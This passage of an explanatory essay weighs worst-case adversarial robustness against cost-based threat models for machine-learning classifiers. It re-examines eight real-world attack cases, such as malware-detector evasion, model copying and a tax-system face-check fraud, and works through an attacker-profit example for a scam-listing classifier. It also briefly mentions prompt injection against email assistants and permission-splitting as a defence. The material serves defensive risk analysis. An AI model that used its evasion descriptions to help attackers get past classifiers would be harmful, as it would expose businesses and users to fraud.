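The robust model in the example can lose up to 8.7 points when r = 10 and up to 48 when r = 100. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, so their advice that most companies shouldn't build robust models depends heavily on how much those companies stand to lose.

It also depends on p, the share of attacks. They suggest that experts recheck a random sample of the model's decisions to estimate an upper limit for p. If the experts check 1,000 decisions and find no attacks, p is probably below 0.3%. This works only if the experts can recognise an attack, and the limit may not hold next month.

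### Eight cases, re-examined

Raff and colleagues then considered which attacks an average company should expect. They judged that attacks requiring full knowledge are impractical, that poisoning is unrealistic, and that companies can handle theft of data and models with other tools. That leaves evasion by attackers with partial or little knowledge. They cite tests in which such attackers succeeded at most a third of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge.

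Raff and colleagues' verdict on poisoning is their least convincing. They recommend attaching a cryptographic signature to each training example and its label, which would reveal any later tampering. But the signature doesn't help if somebody altered the example before the company collected it, as in the attack that used expired web domains. Raff and colleagues acknowledge this route but expect it to be harder for the attacker.

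They also re-examined eight supposedly real-world cases, most of them from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue:

| Case | Why the threat may be limited | Remedy they propose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text from a malware detector's list of trusted programs made malicious files look harmless | Known from researchers' disclosure | A more robust model, one of the few options |
| Researchers copied a translation service through queries | They copied one language pair, and the service has over 100 languages | None needed |
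| A face-recognition company left its code and data on a badly configured server | No confirmed attack on the model | Keep the original data offline, return only "match" or "no match", and add a robust model |
| A printed patch on a hat confused face recognition | The patch attracts attention and works poorly on other models | Crop the images or vary the threshold |
| Researchers copied a company's spam filter and evaded it | Other parts of the detection system still worked | None needed |
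| Fraudsters passed a Chinese tax system's face check | Not limited, since they took $77 million | Fingerprints, or registration in person with a cryptographic key |
| Google accused Microsoft's Bing of copying its search results | Little effect on Google's market share | None needed |
| A sound played during speech fooled a voice check | It seems to need a known room and a fixed distance | Accept only registered phones |

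The researchers see a role for a robust model in two of the eight cases, and the most expensive fraud had a remedy that didn't involve machine learning. But the sample is small and hand-picked, they left out attacks that relied only on human effort, such as the one on the chatbot Tay, and nobody tested the remedies. Some of the reassurance is also doubtful. For example, a thief who wants to sell translations between English and German doesn't need to copy the other languages.

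In both cases where a robust model would help, outsiders could learn about the system in detail, either through a leak or by buying the product and taking it apart. Worst-case tests assume an attacker with this kind of knowledge. A company that sells its detector to the public or builds on openly published weights should therefore treat a fully informed attacker as likely.

### The attacker's sum

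Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to include costs for both attackers and defenders. The designer compares the attacker's benefit with the attacker's cost to judge how likely the attack is, then combines that likelihood with the damage to get the risk. The designer then compares the risk with the cost of a countermeasure.

The first step can be written as a formula. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), the attacker's expected payoff is the probability of success times the value of the target, minus the cost of the attack, and the attacker proceeds only if the result is positive. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer made a similar calculation for every added word. For an attacker who can try many times, the expected profit per attempt is

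profit = s·G − c

where s is the chance of success, G the gain from a success, and c the cost of an attempt.

In an invented example, a shopping site uses a classifier to block scam listings. In a white-box test, which represents the worst case, researchers who have the classifier's parameters get every scam listing past it. Real scammers don't have the parameters, so they prepare listings on a surrogate model, and 10% get through. Each attempt costs $3 for a new account and some manual work, and each successful listing earns $25. On average, a scammer spends $30 for each success, so a rational scammer would go elsewhere.

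Changing any one number reverses the conclusion:

| What changes | Chance of success | Gain per success | Cost per attempt | Expected profit per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10% | $25 | $3 | −$0.50 |
| The site starts selling expensive goods | 10% | $100 | $3 | $7.00 |
| Software does most of the manual work | 10% | $25 | $1 | $1.50 |
| An employee leaks the parameters | 100% | $25 | $3 | $22.00 |

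The site's decision can change too. Suppose a robust classifier would wrongly block an extra 10,000 honest listings a month at a cost of $2 each, or $20,000 in total. While the attack loses money for scammers, the classifier would prevent almost no fraud. Once the site sells expensive goods, scammers might submit 5,000 listings a month and get 500 through. If each of those costs the site $150 in refunds, the monthly damage is $75,000, and the robust classifier is worth using if it stops more than about 27% of the successful scams.

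This calculation assumes that the scammers the classifier stops don't find another way in. If they could earn nearly as much by stealing the accounts of trusted sellers, many would switch, and the robust classifier would save the site much less. A defender therefore has to compare the attacker's routes with one another, as well as with the attacker doing nothing.

The site's original defence requires only the parameters to stay secret. The scammer can know how the classifier works, how the site bans accounts and what each attempt costs, and still lose money. The last row of the table shows how much the defence depends on this secrecy.

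### Where the two sides disagree

One disagreement is about the size of the worst loss. If the shopping site is wrong about scammers, complaints will reveal the mistake and it can change the classifier. Other losses can't be reversed. Suppose a company worth $1 billion faces a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that would cost $5 billion. The expected loss is $5 million a year, so a defence that costs $6 million a year looks wasteful, but without it the company has a small chance of being destroyed each year. Calculating an attacker's profit is also a poor way to predict what attackers who don't want money will do. Raff and colleagues recommend that governments, banks and companies whose models end up in other people's products take robustness seriously, partly because hostile states can pursue many kinds of attack at once.

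A defender can also limit the worst loss without a robust model. Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing language model applications on the assumption that prompt injection will sometimes succeed, for example by giving separate models different permissions. An assistant that can read email but can't send it or open web links is less dangerous when it obeys a malicious message. This is worst-case planning for the whole system, and it may be easier than making the model resist every malicious message.

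The two sides also differ over how quickly attacks will get cheaper. In the example, the scammer's cost has to fall only from $3 to $2.50 for the attack to break even. If costs halve every year, this takes about three months. If each attempt cost $20 instead, it would take three years, long enough to build a better defence. In general, an unprofitable attack breaks even after

T · log₂(c / (s·G))

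where T is the time in which costs halve. Nobody has a reliable figure for T, and it probably differs between attacks.

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) values an attack as the profit from each victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the weakness and building the attack. That cost is currently high, so criminals have to attack popular software to make money. If language models reduce it, systems with few users become worth attacking. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* adds that attackers can also use AI tools built for ordinary work or for defence. Raff and colleagues expect that if companies improve only their conventional security, an adversarial attack will "eventually become the lowest-effort attack vector". They therefore want companies to include robustness in their long-term plans, so their disagreement with the worst-case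 view is partly about timing.

The papers disagree less about research than their titles suggest. Apruzzese and colleagues say it is reasonable for researchers to assume that attackers have perfect knowledge and for companies to prioritise common threats. Raff and colleagues defend research on attacks even if no real ones occur, because it reveals what models learn. Carlini and colleagues say that a study's purpose should determine its method, so a defence for one spam filter whose attackers can't access the model needs a different evaluation from a study of a self-driving car's worst-case behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues don't recommend how much risk an organisation should accept.

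The shopping site can't work out from a robust accuracy of zero how much money it will lose, and researchers can't conclude from a year without attacks that the classifier is robust. But a claim about costs can be tested as strictly as a claim about robustness. The site could hire skilled testers, give them what a scammer would have, and count the money and hours they spend on each listing that gets through. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest estimating such labour from the time it takes to write the attack's code. If the testers need less than $25 per success, the claim that scammers can't profit is false.
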